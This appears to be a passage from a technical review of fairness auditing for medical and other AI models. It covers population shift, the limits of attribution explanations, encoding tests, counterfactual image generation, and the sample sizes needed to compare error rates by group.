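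Reading a model's internals without changing them is less informative. Pearman and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would give a stereotyped answer. Most were accurate, with or without written reasoning. This shows that the activations contain information about the coming answer, but not that gender caused that answer. Similarly, finding demographic information inside an image model does not show that the model uses it.

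Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that adapts a model to human preferences. Post-training increased the hiring advantage of female and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Inside one of the models, disability also had the least favorable shift of the three attributes, but even that shift was slightly positive when averaged over the layers. An auditor who looked only at this average could have concluded that post-training helped disabled applicants.

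The editing method also requires someone to choose the attribute in advance. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and two genders, so their result does not show that the edited models treated disabled or older applicants fairly. An outside auditor usually cannot access a proprietary model's activations, but can still change the details on a résumé and compare the decisions.

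## What can explanations tell us when the population changes?

A hospital may use a model on patients who differ from those it was tested on, which is called a population shift. Diagnoses for these patients can arrive months later or never, so several research groups have tried to use explanations as an early warning. Whether this can work depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of population shift

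*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* attributes changes in medical images to new equipment, new clinical protocols and different patients. But a population can also change without changing the images much. The table separates three kinds of shift, using definitions adapted from *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025).

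| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The images (covariate shift) | The chance of illness for any given image | A clinic starts to receive more photographs of older eyes |
| How common the disease is (label shift) | What ill people's images look like, and healthy people's | A network from a specialist clinic moves to general screening |
| How images relate to the truth (concept shift) | The mix of images | Lung shadows that used to mean pneumonia now often come from another disease |

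Real shifts usually combine these. A disease can also look different in a new population, just as it can between demographic groups.

If the disease becomes more or less common, the share of flagged patients who are ill can change even if the network works exactly as before. Suppose a network has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people. If 20% are ill, the network flags 160 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 67% of flagged patients are ill. If only 5% are ill, it flags 40 of the 50 ill people and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so 30% of flagged patients are ill.

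Much larger differences occur in practice. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six collections of chest X-rays, in which the share of images showing pneumothorax ranged from 0.3% to 28.4%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 2% of flagged images would show pneumothorax in the collection with the lowest share and 76% in the collection with the highest.

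The map for any given image would be the same in both places, but the average explanation would change because a smaller share of people would be ill. If a feature contributes 2 points on average for ill people and nothing for healthy people, its average over everyone falls from 0.4 to 0.1 when prevalence falls from 20% to 5%. An auditor comparing two demographic groups could mistake such a difference for unequal treatment.

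Counting flags is a simpler way to detect this shift. In the example, the share of people flagged falls from 24% to 13.5%. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the clinic can even work out the new prevalence p from

0.135 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 5%. But the clinic cannot check from the images alone whether sensitivity and specificity really are unchanged.

### Two outcomes with the same explanations

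An explanation is calculated from the model and the input, without the true diagnosis, so changing the diagnosis cannot change the explanation. Suppose a network flags 200 of 1,000 patients at a new hospital, and 200 of the 1,000 are ill. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who are ill | 150 | 100 |
| Ill patients the network misses | 50 | 100 |
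| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 6.25% | 12.5% |

The two columns have the same images, network, scores and maps, and differ only in which patients are ill. An auditor who sees everything except the diagnoses must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, even if a sensitivity of 75% is acceptable and 50% is not.

The same problem arises with groups. Sensitivity differs by 25 points if women have outcome 1 and men have outcome 2, but it is equal if both have outcome 1. Comparing the maps cannot distinguish these cases, however finely the comparison measures explanation consistency. More faithful maps would not help, because a perfectly faithful map shows what the network computes, and the network computes the same thing in both cases.

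The argument covers every check that uses only the model and its inputs, including checks of the model's confidence or internal activations. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) applies it to feature contributions. Suppose an outcome used to equal 2a + b, where a and b are features, and now equals a + 2b. If the features have not changed, their contributions to the old model's predictions stay the same, even though those predictions are now wrong. A model retrained on the new outcomes would have different contributions, but retraining requires those outcomes.

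One option is to assume that images relate to illness as they did before. This may be reasonable if a hospital has only extended its opening hours, but much less so if it has started to treat a new population. The other option is to obtain some diagnoses. If doctors checked 50 randomly chosen flagged patients, they would find about 38 ill people in outcome 1 and 25 in outcome 2, give or take three or four. That would usually be enough to tell the outcomes apart in this example, where the total number of ill people is known. A real hospital would also have to follow up some patients the network did not flag.

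### How explanations can give a warning

When the inputs change, explanations often change too. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses this to monitor models on tabular data. Its method works like the test that compares SHAP contributions between demographic groups, except that the second classifier is trained to distinguish the original population from the new one. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 raises an alarm, and the classifier's weights indicate which features contribute to the change. When Mougan Navarro applied a model trained on Californian census data from 2014 to other parts of the United States in 2018, the alarm was strongest for Puerto Rico, mainly because of people's place of birth.

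Monitoring contributions has some advantages over monitoring the inputs. SHAP assigns a contribution of zero to any feature the model ignores, so a change in that feature doesn't trigger an alert. Contributions can also reveal a change in how features combine. In one simulation, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. Tests of the individual features detected no change, but their contributions clearly differed. However, the simulation used 50,000 people from each population, and a hospital with a few hundred new patients could easily miss such a small change.

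An alarm can go off even when the model is no less accurate than before. Suppose a model predicts an outcome by adding two features, and the true outcome is also their sum. In the original population, the first feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. In the new population, the ranges are swapped. Each feature's contribution changes completely, but the predictions remain just as accurate. Accuracy can also collapse without an alarm, as in the two-outcome example. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to the true outcome or predict a loss of performance. They also leave open whether it would work on images.

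In one experiment in the thesis, Mougan Navarro trained income models without one ethnic group, then added members of that group to the new data in growing proportions. The alarm rose with the proportion added, with a correlation of 0.98. A standard statistical test on the raw inputs did just as well, at 0.99, so the explanations were not needed to detect the new group. The strength of the alarm also depended on the model. With Asian people as the new group, at a ratio of 0.5, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across the combinations of model and second classifier. Neither result shows whether the models made more mistakes for the new group.

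### Did the alarms track errors?

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, compared explanations with errors by group. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the COMPAS data about reoffending. They then added noise to the age and race features and applied the model without retraining it.

| | Protected group | Privileged group |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, original data | 37.8% | 10.2% |
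| False positive rate, weak noise | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| False positive rate, strong noise | 70.4% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy, original data | 63.9% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy, strong noise | 59.8% | 63.6% |

With strong noise, the gap in false positive rates grew from 27.7 to 34.2 points, but the SHAP explanations gave little sign of this. Age was not among the five most important features before or after, and the feature rankings stayed largely stable. Zafar and colleagues conclude that stable explanations are an insufficient proxy for fairness.

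That conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not show that SHAP contributions failed to reflect the change. The researchers compared only which features ranked highest and in what order. Since contributions add up to the model's output, they cannot all have stayed the same while the false positive rate nearly doubled. A test of the full contributions, like the one in *Explanation Shift*, might well have detected the change.

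A simple count of the people flagged in each group might also have revealed the change. False positive rates rose by 26 to 33 points, yet accuracy fell by only about 4, so the model must also have caught more of the people who did reoffend. It was therefore flagging far more people in both groups. A count would have shown this without any outcome data, although it could not have shown how many of the extra flags were wrong.

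Zafar and colleagues propose a monitoring system that combines SHAP rankings, a decision tree that imitates the model, a test for changes in the inputs, and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence. The system raised an alarm in all 22 conditions they tested, including one, using data on consumer spending, where the AUROC had moved only from 0.8700 to 0.8699. They acknowledge that they did not run it on unchanged data to see how often it raises false alarms. Because it raised an alarm in every test, its alarms cannot be used to tell whether any group's errors have increased, or which group's.

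The most direct evidence for medical images is *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, published in November 2026. It measures how concentrated Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP explanations are on a region of the chest, correcting for the region's size. For example, a region that covers 40% of an image and receives 60% of the credit has a concentration of 60/40 = 1.5. Haupt and colleagues did not make this correction when they used the in-lung share to compare men and women.

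The researchers predicted that explanations would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and less concentrated for false positives than for true positives. They also predicted that combining this measure with the network's confidence would help find its errors. The explanations did shift between hospitals, but they did not identify errors. The relationship between a map's concentration and whether the prediction was correct depended on the hospital, and for the convolutional network it reversed from one hospital to another. An auditor who learned at one hospital to distrust maps with little activation on the chest could therefore have been misled at the next.

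According to the study, a class activation map in the simplest network design only rearranges the score, so it cannot provide an independent check on whether the score is right.

Other methods monitor the predictions instead. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models, since models that give different answers for the same patient cannot all be right. They aim to raise an alarm only for shifts that harm performance, and they report few false alarms for harmless ones. But models can agree and all be wrong, so this method too needs an assumption about how inputs relate to the correct answers.

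Harm to a single group is even harder to detect. According to *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), no earlier method was designed specifically to detect shifts that disproportionately harm a subgroup. The paper offers a test that searches for subgroups on which the model's performance has fallen by an unacceptable amount. Measuring that fall requires true outcomes, but explanation monitoring was meant to work without them.

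### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence on whether fairness itself carries over to new hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, to identify pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a clear X-ray. The networks differed in their settings and training methods, and some methods discouraged demographic shortcuts. The researchers compared groups by age, race, sex, and sex combined with race, concentrating on missed diseases and on ill people's X-rays labeled as clear.

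On new images from Boston, ordinary training produced a gap of 20 points in missed cases of enlarged heart between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Several methods that corrected for shortcuts could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar.

The team then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each of 16 combinations of task and demographic characteristic, they calculated the correlation between the networks' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere. If fairness carried over reliably, every correlation would be close to 1. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, which means that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were positive but below 0.5. But overall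 AUROC carried over well in every case.

Some of this inconsistency may come from pooling the five collections. Patients aged 80 or over make up 22.6% of the Spanish collection but 0.9% of one of the American ones, so comparing age groups partly means comparing hospitals. The comparisons by race avoid this problem because only one collection records race.

A further example does not involve pooling. A network trained on CheXpert, the collection from Stanford, wrongly labeled ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. When the researchers applied it to the Boston images, the difference was 3.2 points. They explain such changes with the equation

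gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

The error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so nearly the whole gap came from the unequal effect of the move. An audit of maps or errors at Stanford could not have found the gap because it did not yet exist.

### What predicted fairness at new sites

Yang and colleagues tested ways for a hospital to choose a network before it has local diagnoses. On average, choosing the network whose internal features carried the least information about patients' demographic group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the original tests. They measured this information by freezing the network and training a simple classifier to predict the group from its features. The comparison covered 42 combinations of new site, task and characteristic, and judged each chosen network against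 the one that turned out to be fairest at the new site. Among the training methods, one designed to remove demographic information from the features gave the smallest average gaps at new sites.

The check is useful because it requires no diagnoses from the new hospital. But the reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, make the evidence look stronger than it is. They come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results, and taking more resamples makes a p-value smaller without adding any hospitals. The 42 combinations also use the same five collections and many of the same networks.

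The finding also does not mean that a network with little demographic information will be fair at a particular hospital. The two-outcome argument applies to this check too. Some demographic information may also be medically relevant. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex, which causes real differences in breast cancer risk, and say that a model should not ignore it in such cases.

An attribution map does not measure how much a network's features reveal about a patient's group. The maps can highlight the lungs in every patient even when the features behind them also encode the patient's group, so comparing maps would be a poor substitute for testing the features directly.

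### Unfamiliar diseases and skin tone

When a model does badly on a new population, the most visible demographic difference may not be the main reason. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) examined this for skin disease in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. Most training images show skin cancer and related growths on light skin. Patients at a general clinic in a poorer region may have darker skin, but also far more eczema and infections, so either the skin tone or the mix of diseases could cause errors.

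The researchers tested a network trained on skin cancer images, two general dermatology models (DermLIP and MONET) and DINOv3, which has no dermatology training. They kept each model's internal features fixed and trained a simple classifier on top for each task. One image collection had similar diagnoses across skin tones, and another had varied skin tones but mostly conditions other than cancer. The cancer network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on familiar conditions to 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. The gap between skin tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models, but its direction was not consistent, as the cancer network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

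These raw figures are not directly comparable, a limitation noted in the paper. The skin tone test had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.50. The familiar conditions had eight categories and the unfamiliar ones seven, so guessing would score 0.125 and 0.14 respectively. The last two columns of the table correct for this by giving each difference as a share of the range between guessing and a perfect score.

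| Model | Fall on unfamiliar conditions | Skin tone gap | Fall, corrected | Skin tone gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer network | 0.41 | 0.14 | 49% | 28% |
| DermLIP | 0.16 | 0.14 | 20% | 28% |
| MONET | 0.18 | 0.10 | 22% | 20% |
| DINOv3 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 20% | 36% |

After the correction, the cancer network is the only one for which unfamiliar conditions clearly matter more than skin tone. The skin tone gaps are very uncertain because each group has only 55 to 77 test images. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.1 between the best and worst of the three. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a network trained only on cancer can fail on other skin diseases whatever the patient's skin tone.

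A separate test suggests why. For each image, Kunwor and colleagues found the ten images with the most similar features and measured what share showed the same type of condition. For the cancer network, this share was 42 percentage points above chance on familiar conditions but only 6 points above chance on unfamiliar ones, so its features hardly distinguished the new diseases. A map could still highlight the rash on every patient's skin, because finding a rash is easier than telling eczema from ringworm.

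### When only the mix of groups changes

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose a way to train models for populations with a different mix of groups. They start from the overall share of people who receive a positive prediction. If the model selects a share r₀ of one group and r₁ of the other, and the second group makes up a share π of the population, then

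overall share selected = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

With r₀ = 80% and r₁ = 40%, the model selects 80% of a population made up only of the first group, 60% of an evenly mixed one and 40% of one made up only of the second group. The selection rate changes linearly with the second group's share of the population, and the slope is the gap between the groups' rates. If there is no gap, the mix makes no difference. The same reasoning works for sensitivity if π is the second group's share of the people who are ill.

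Taturyan and colleagues' method trains many simple models on data reweighted to represent different mixes of groups, then blends them so that the overall share stays close to a chosen target for every mix. On income and reoffending data, it kept closer to the target than the alternatives, although on the income data it sometimes gave up more accuracy to do so. They also trained it on census data from California and tested it on 11 other states. It again stayed closest to the target, but the share still varied somewhat between states, which they attribute to the states differing in more than their mix of groups.

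That exception matters because the guarantee assumes that the data within each group stay the same. Each group's error rates then stay the same too, so any model with equal error rates in the old population would keep them in the new one. The method adds control over the overall share of positive predictions. It does not protect against changes in error rates within groups, such as those that occurred when the chest X-ray network moved from Stanford to Boston, which were larger for women than for men.

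## What can each kind of audit certify?

A hospital can audit a model by examining its explanations, testing whether its internal features reveal patients' demographic group, changing the apparent group in an image, or counting its errors in each group. Each audit supports a different claim, and only counting errors by group measures a performance gap.

### Attribution audits

An auditor can use SHAP's contributions to divide a gap in average scores exactly among the features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that contributions cannot generally support further conclusions auditors often want to draw, for example that raising a feature with a positive contribution would raise the person's score, or that a feature with no contribution has no effect.

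Suppose a model uses a single blood test, and SHAP's base value is the model's average score for three people with results of 2, 5 and 8. The table gives the scores from two invented models.

| Blood test result | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Score from Model B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both models give the three people an average score of (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. Under either model, a patient with a result of 5 scores 2, which is 1 above the average, so the blood test contributes +1. But if the result rose to 6, Model A's score would go up and Model B's would go down. An auditor who sees only the contribution cannot tell which model produced it.

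The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's contributions add up to the person's output minus the average output over a baseline, which is a reference set of inputs. A linear method gives each feature the contribution it would get on its own whenever the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature. SHAP, as software usually calculates it, and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The proof also makes two assumptions:

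1. The feature can vary over a range around the person's value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to show either of the behaviors the auditor wants to tell apart within the range, and to follow straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the score rises or falls with a feature. For any rule based on the contributions,

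chance of recognizing a rise + chance of recognizing a fall ≤ 1

where each chance is for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, so contributions may still be informative about a particular model. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods such as LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing, but the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. Identifying important pixels is harder than finding an important region, so the result is weak evidence against heatmaps in general.

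The theorem covers heatmaps from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. By the definitions above, it does not cover Grad-CAM, which uses no baseline and whose maps do not generally add up to the difference in output. This does not make Grad-CAM reliable, since there is no corresponding proof that its maps predict how the score would respond to a change in the image.

An auditor can learn what a feature does more directly by changing it and running the model again. The number of runs needed depends on how many features the auditor has to vary together. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output cannot change faster than the features do. An auditor then needs roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, their formula gives about five runs. For a yes-or-no entry such as sex in a loan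 application, one extra run shows what happens when only that entry changes.

The theorem is about how a feature affects one person's score. Even a method that measured this effect perfectly could not certify equal error rates, because the same explanations can occur with different true diagnoses.

### Can any explanation certify fairness?

Popoola and Sheppard claim more broadly that explanation methods applied to a finished model are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They use "procedural fairness" to mean that explanations do not depend on the group among people who are alike in every relevant feature. They imagine two models that give the same outputs on every input an auditor checks, although only one is fair to the people it is used on. A method that uses only inputs and outputs must explain both models in the same way, so it cannot tell them apart.

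The argument is sound for an auditor who cannot check the inputs that matter, but it does not fully support the claim. It does not cover Grad-CAM and other methods that use a network's internals. The problem also isn't specific to explanations, since a model that behaves differently during an audit will produce misleading error counts too. The argument concerns the reasons for decisions, so it does not address whether error rates are equal.

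Two of the survey's citations also provide less support than it suggests. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) warns against using explanations as proof of a fair decision process, because developers can deliberately make them look fair. Popoola and Sheppard describe that paper as an impossibility result, but its conclusion is about widely used methods, and it proposes more robust versions of them. They also cite *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) as evidence that minorities get worse explanations, but its stated aim is to explain a model's unfairness with Shapley values, the averaging method behind SHAP. In their audits, Balagopalan and colleagues measured explanation quality directly and often found it worst for the largest group.

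The survey has a stronger argument about cause and effect. Testing procedural fairness means comparing a person's explanation with the one they would have received as a member of another group, but real data include each person only once. An auditor must therefore find comparable people or construct an altered version of each person. Either way, the auditor must decide which differences between groups are relevant, and no explanation method can determine this.

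### Tests of what a model encodes

Yang and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's demographic group from a network's internal features. Glocker and colleagues examined what such a test can establish by applying it to race in chest X-rays, using networks with very different training. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two in the CheXpert collection.

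| Training of the network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted from a network that was never trained on X-rays about as well as from networks trained to detect disease. A high score on this test therefore does not show that a network learned to recognize race while learning to detect disease.

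A classifier's ability to detect race from a network's features does not show that the network uses race in its decisions. Suppose a network has two features, and belonging to Group B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If the classifier subtracts the second feature from the first, its result will differ by 2 between the groups. But if the disease score is the sum of the two features, the changes cancel and group membership does not affect the score.

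Glocker and colleagues looked for signs that the networks used race by examining the main directions in which the features varied. They found no strong evidence that the networks did. However, scores for fluid around the lungs were slightly shifted for Black patients, and they caution that their visual inspection could have missed weak relationships.

Favoring a network whose features contain no information about the group can make errors less equal. Petersen and colleagues point out that if the features have the same distribution in every group, the model must flag the same share of each group. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill in Group 1 and 400 in Group 2, and the model flags 300 people in both. At best, it flags all 200 ill people in Group 1 along with 100 healthy ones, and 300 of the 400 ill people in Group 2. Sensitivity is then 100% in Group 1 and 75% in Group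 2. A perfect model would fail an audit that checks the features for group information, because it would flag 200 people in Group 1 and 400 in Group 2.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half of the positive cases from one group to change its prevalence. They then compared ordinary training with two alternatives, one that removed group information from the features across everyone and one that removed it separately among positive and negative cases. The table gives the equalized odds gaps in percentage points.

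| Task | Ordinary training | Removed across everyone | Removed within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Occupation (Dutch data) | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Crime | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Credit default | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Reoffending | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Removing group information for everyone widened the gap in four of the five tabular datasets and lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 in all five. In the X-ray tasks, it halved or nearly halved the gap. But the difference between groups in the chance that a flagged patient was ill roughly doubled, from 8 to 16 points for fluid in the lungs and from 9 to 17 points for an enlarged heart.

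The removal was also incomplete. In the X-ray tasks, a classifier could still predict patients' group with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods left some information behind. Yang and colleagues, for example, found that networks with the least demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals. The two sets of results could be compatible, because reducing unnecessary information may help even where removing all of it does harm.

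Removing the information within each class usually worked better, because removing it completely would guarantee equal error rates. However, this method requires true diagnoses and can erase real differences in how a disease appears. The crime data, the exception in the table, had fewer than 80 cases in one subgroup.

An encoding test can certify only whether particular classifiers could predict the group from the features in a particular dataset. Petersen and colleagues note that the result may not hold in another dataset, even for the same network.

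### Altering the patient's apparent group

Changing the name on a résumé leaves the applicant's qualifications intact, but nobody can take an X-ray of the same patient as a member of another group. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, generate the missing images instead:

1. Train an image generator on chest X-rays labeled with patients' self-reported race, and train it to separate race from everything else in the image.
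2. Generate an Asian, a Black and a White version of each test X-ray.
3. Run the disease model on all the versions.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the predictions depend on the version, and raise an alarm if they do.

The first test of the approach used 1,000 simple models and synthetic data. Because the data were numbers rather than images, the researchers could calculate the true effect of changing the group. They counted a model as biased if changing the group changed its expected prediction in more than 20% of cases. The method caught 96.1% of the biased models and wrongly flagged 22.0% of the others.

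The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common biased models are. If 200 of 1,000 models are biased, the method flags 192 of them and 176 of the 800 fair ones, so only 52% of its alarms are correct. It passes 624 fair models and 8 biased ones, so 99% of its passes are correct. For a hospital, an alarm is a reason to investigate, and a pass is fairly strong evidence that the model is fair, provided the method works as well on the hospital's images.

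Some of the false alarms may be partly justified, because a model counted as fair even if changing the group affected its predictions in up to 20% of cases. The statistical test can detect such a dependence.

In tests on two collections of real chest X-rays, with 100 networks for each, the method caught about 96% of the biased networks and flagged about 15% of the least biased ones. If one network in five were biased, about 62% of the flagged networks would be biased. But the true effect of changing a patient's race is unknown, so Ma and colleagues used their generator's internal representation to decide which networks were biased. Any flaw in the generator could therefore affect both the test and the classifications they checked it against.

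The generated images passed several checks. A separate classifier recognized the intended race in 89% to 94% of them, and networks trained to distinguish real images from generated ones did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. But the comparison of real and generated images used only healthy patients, so it did not test whether the generator preserves signs of disease. If the generator made a patch of fluid fainter while changing the apparent race, the disease model's prediction might change because of the fainter fluid, and the auditor would wrongly call the model biased. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such failures could lead the test to reject a fair model or accept an unfair one, and they recommend that radiologists inspect the images.

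It is also unclear what the generator should hold fixed. Petersen and colleagues give the example of sex, which affects torso shape, tissue, organ size and sometimes how a disease appears. If the altered image changes all of these, a different output from the model may be justified. If it changes only some, the result depends on which ones the researchers chose.

Even with perfect images, a pass would certify only that the model's predictions do not depend on the patient's apparent group. The model could still miss more ill people in a group whose disease is fainter or whose images are less clear.

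### Counting errors by group

To certify that error rates are similar, a hospital needs patients with confirmed diagnoses. For two groups with n ill patients each and a sensitivity of about s, the 95% margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(2s(1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.8 and n = 250, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.32/250) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The table shows how the margin shrinks with more patients. The last column assumes that 10% of people are ill and that the hospital confirms everyone's diagnosis.

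| Ill patients per group | Margin in points | People to diagnose per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 7.0 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 10,000 |
| 3,100 | 2.0 | 31,000 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many patients. A hospital that observed no gap with 250 ill patients per group could not certify that the true gap is below 5 points, because its data would be compatible with a gap of up to about 7 points in either direction. If there were truly no gap, the hospital would need about 1,350 ill patients per group to have an 80% chance of certifying that the gap is below 5 points.

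The precision of a comparison between groups depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. In CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues had 12,152 X-rays showing fluid around the lungs from White patients, but only 897 from Black patients. Sensitivity was 77% for White patients (interval 76% to 78%) and 71% for Black patients (interval 68% to 74%). Adding more White patients would hardly have improved the comparison. The real uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals show, because many patients had several X-rays. A hospital that compares many groups also has to allow for the gap expected by chance between the highest and lowest rates.

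A count of errors does not identify the cause of a gap. Glocker and colleagues found that, on the Boston X-rays, a network trained at Stanford had the same underdiagnosis gap between Black and White patients as the network trained in Boston. This suggests that the gap came at least partly from the patients in the test set.

The result is also limited to the model version, threshold and population in the test, and it is only as good as the diagnoses.

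### What regulators ask for

US and EU rules treat subgroup performance and explanations separately. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software, which is not legally binding, recommends that developers report performance for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity.

In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, when appropriate, its performance for the specific groups it is intended for. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any capabilities that help explain its output. Similar explanations across groups do not replace the information about performance. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law.

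### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| These features account for the gap in average scores | Contributions that add up to the score, averaged for each group | A new model version, or a change in the people or the baseline |
| Changing this feature would not change this person's score | Repeated runs of the model with different values | An effect at values the auditor did not try, or when other features also change |
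| The model's features do not reveal patients' group | Several classifiers that cannot predict the group better than chance | A more capable classifier, or a different population |
| Predictions do not depend on the apparent group | Altered images, with checks that they preserve signs of disease | A generator that changes those signs or leaves traces of the original group |
| Sensitivity differs by less than 5 points | Confirmed diagnoses for enough ill patients in each group, with the whole interval inside 5 points | Biased diagnoses, or a new threshold, model version or population |
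| Equalized odds holds within 5 points | The same evidence for sensitivity, plus enough healthy patients to compare false positive rates | The same changes, or a gap in either error rate that exceeds the limit |
| Error rates will remain similar at another hospital | Confirmed diagnoses from that hospital | Later changes in its patients, equipment or diagnostic practice |
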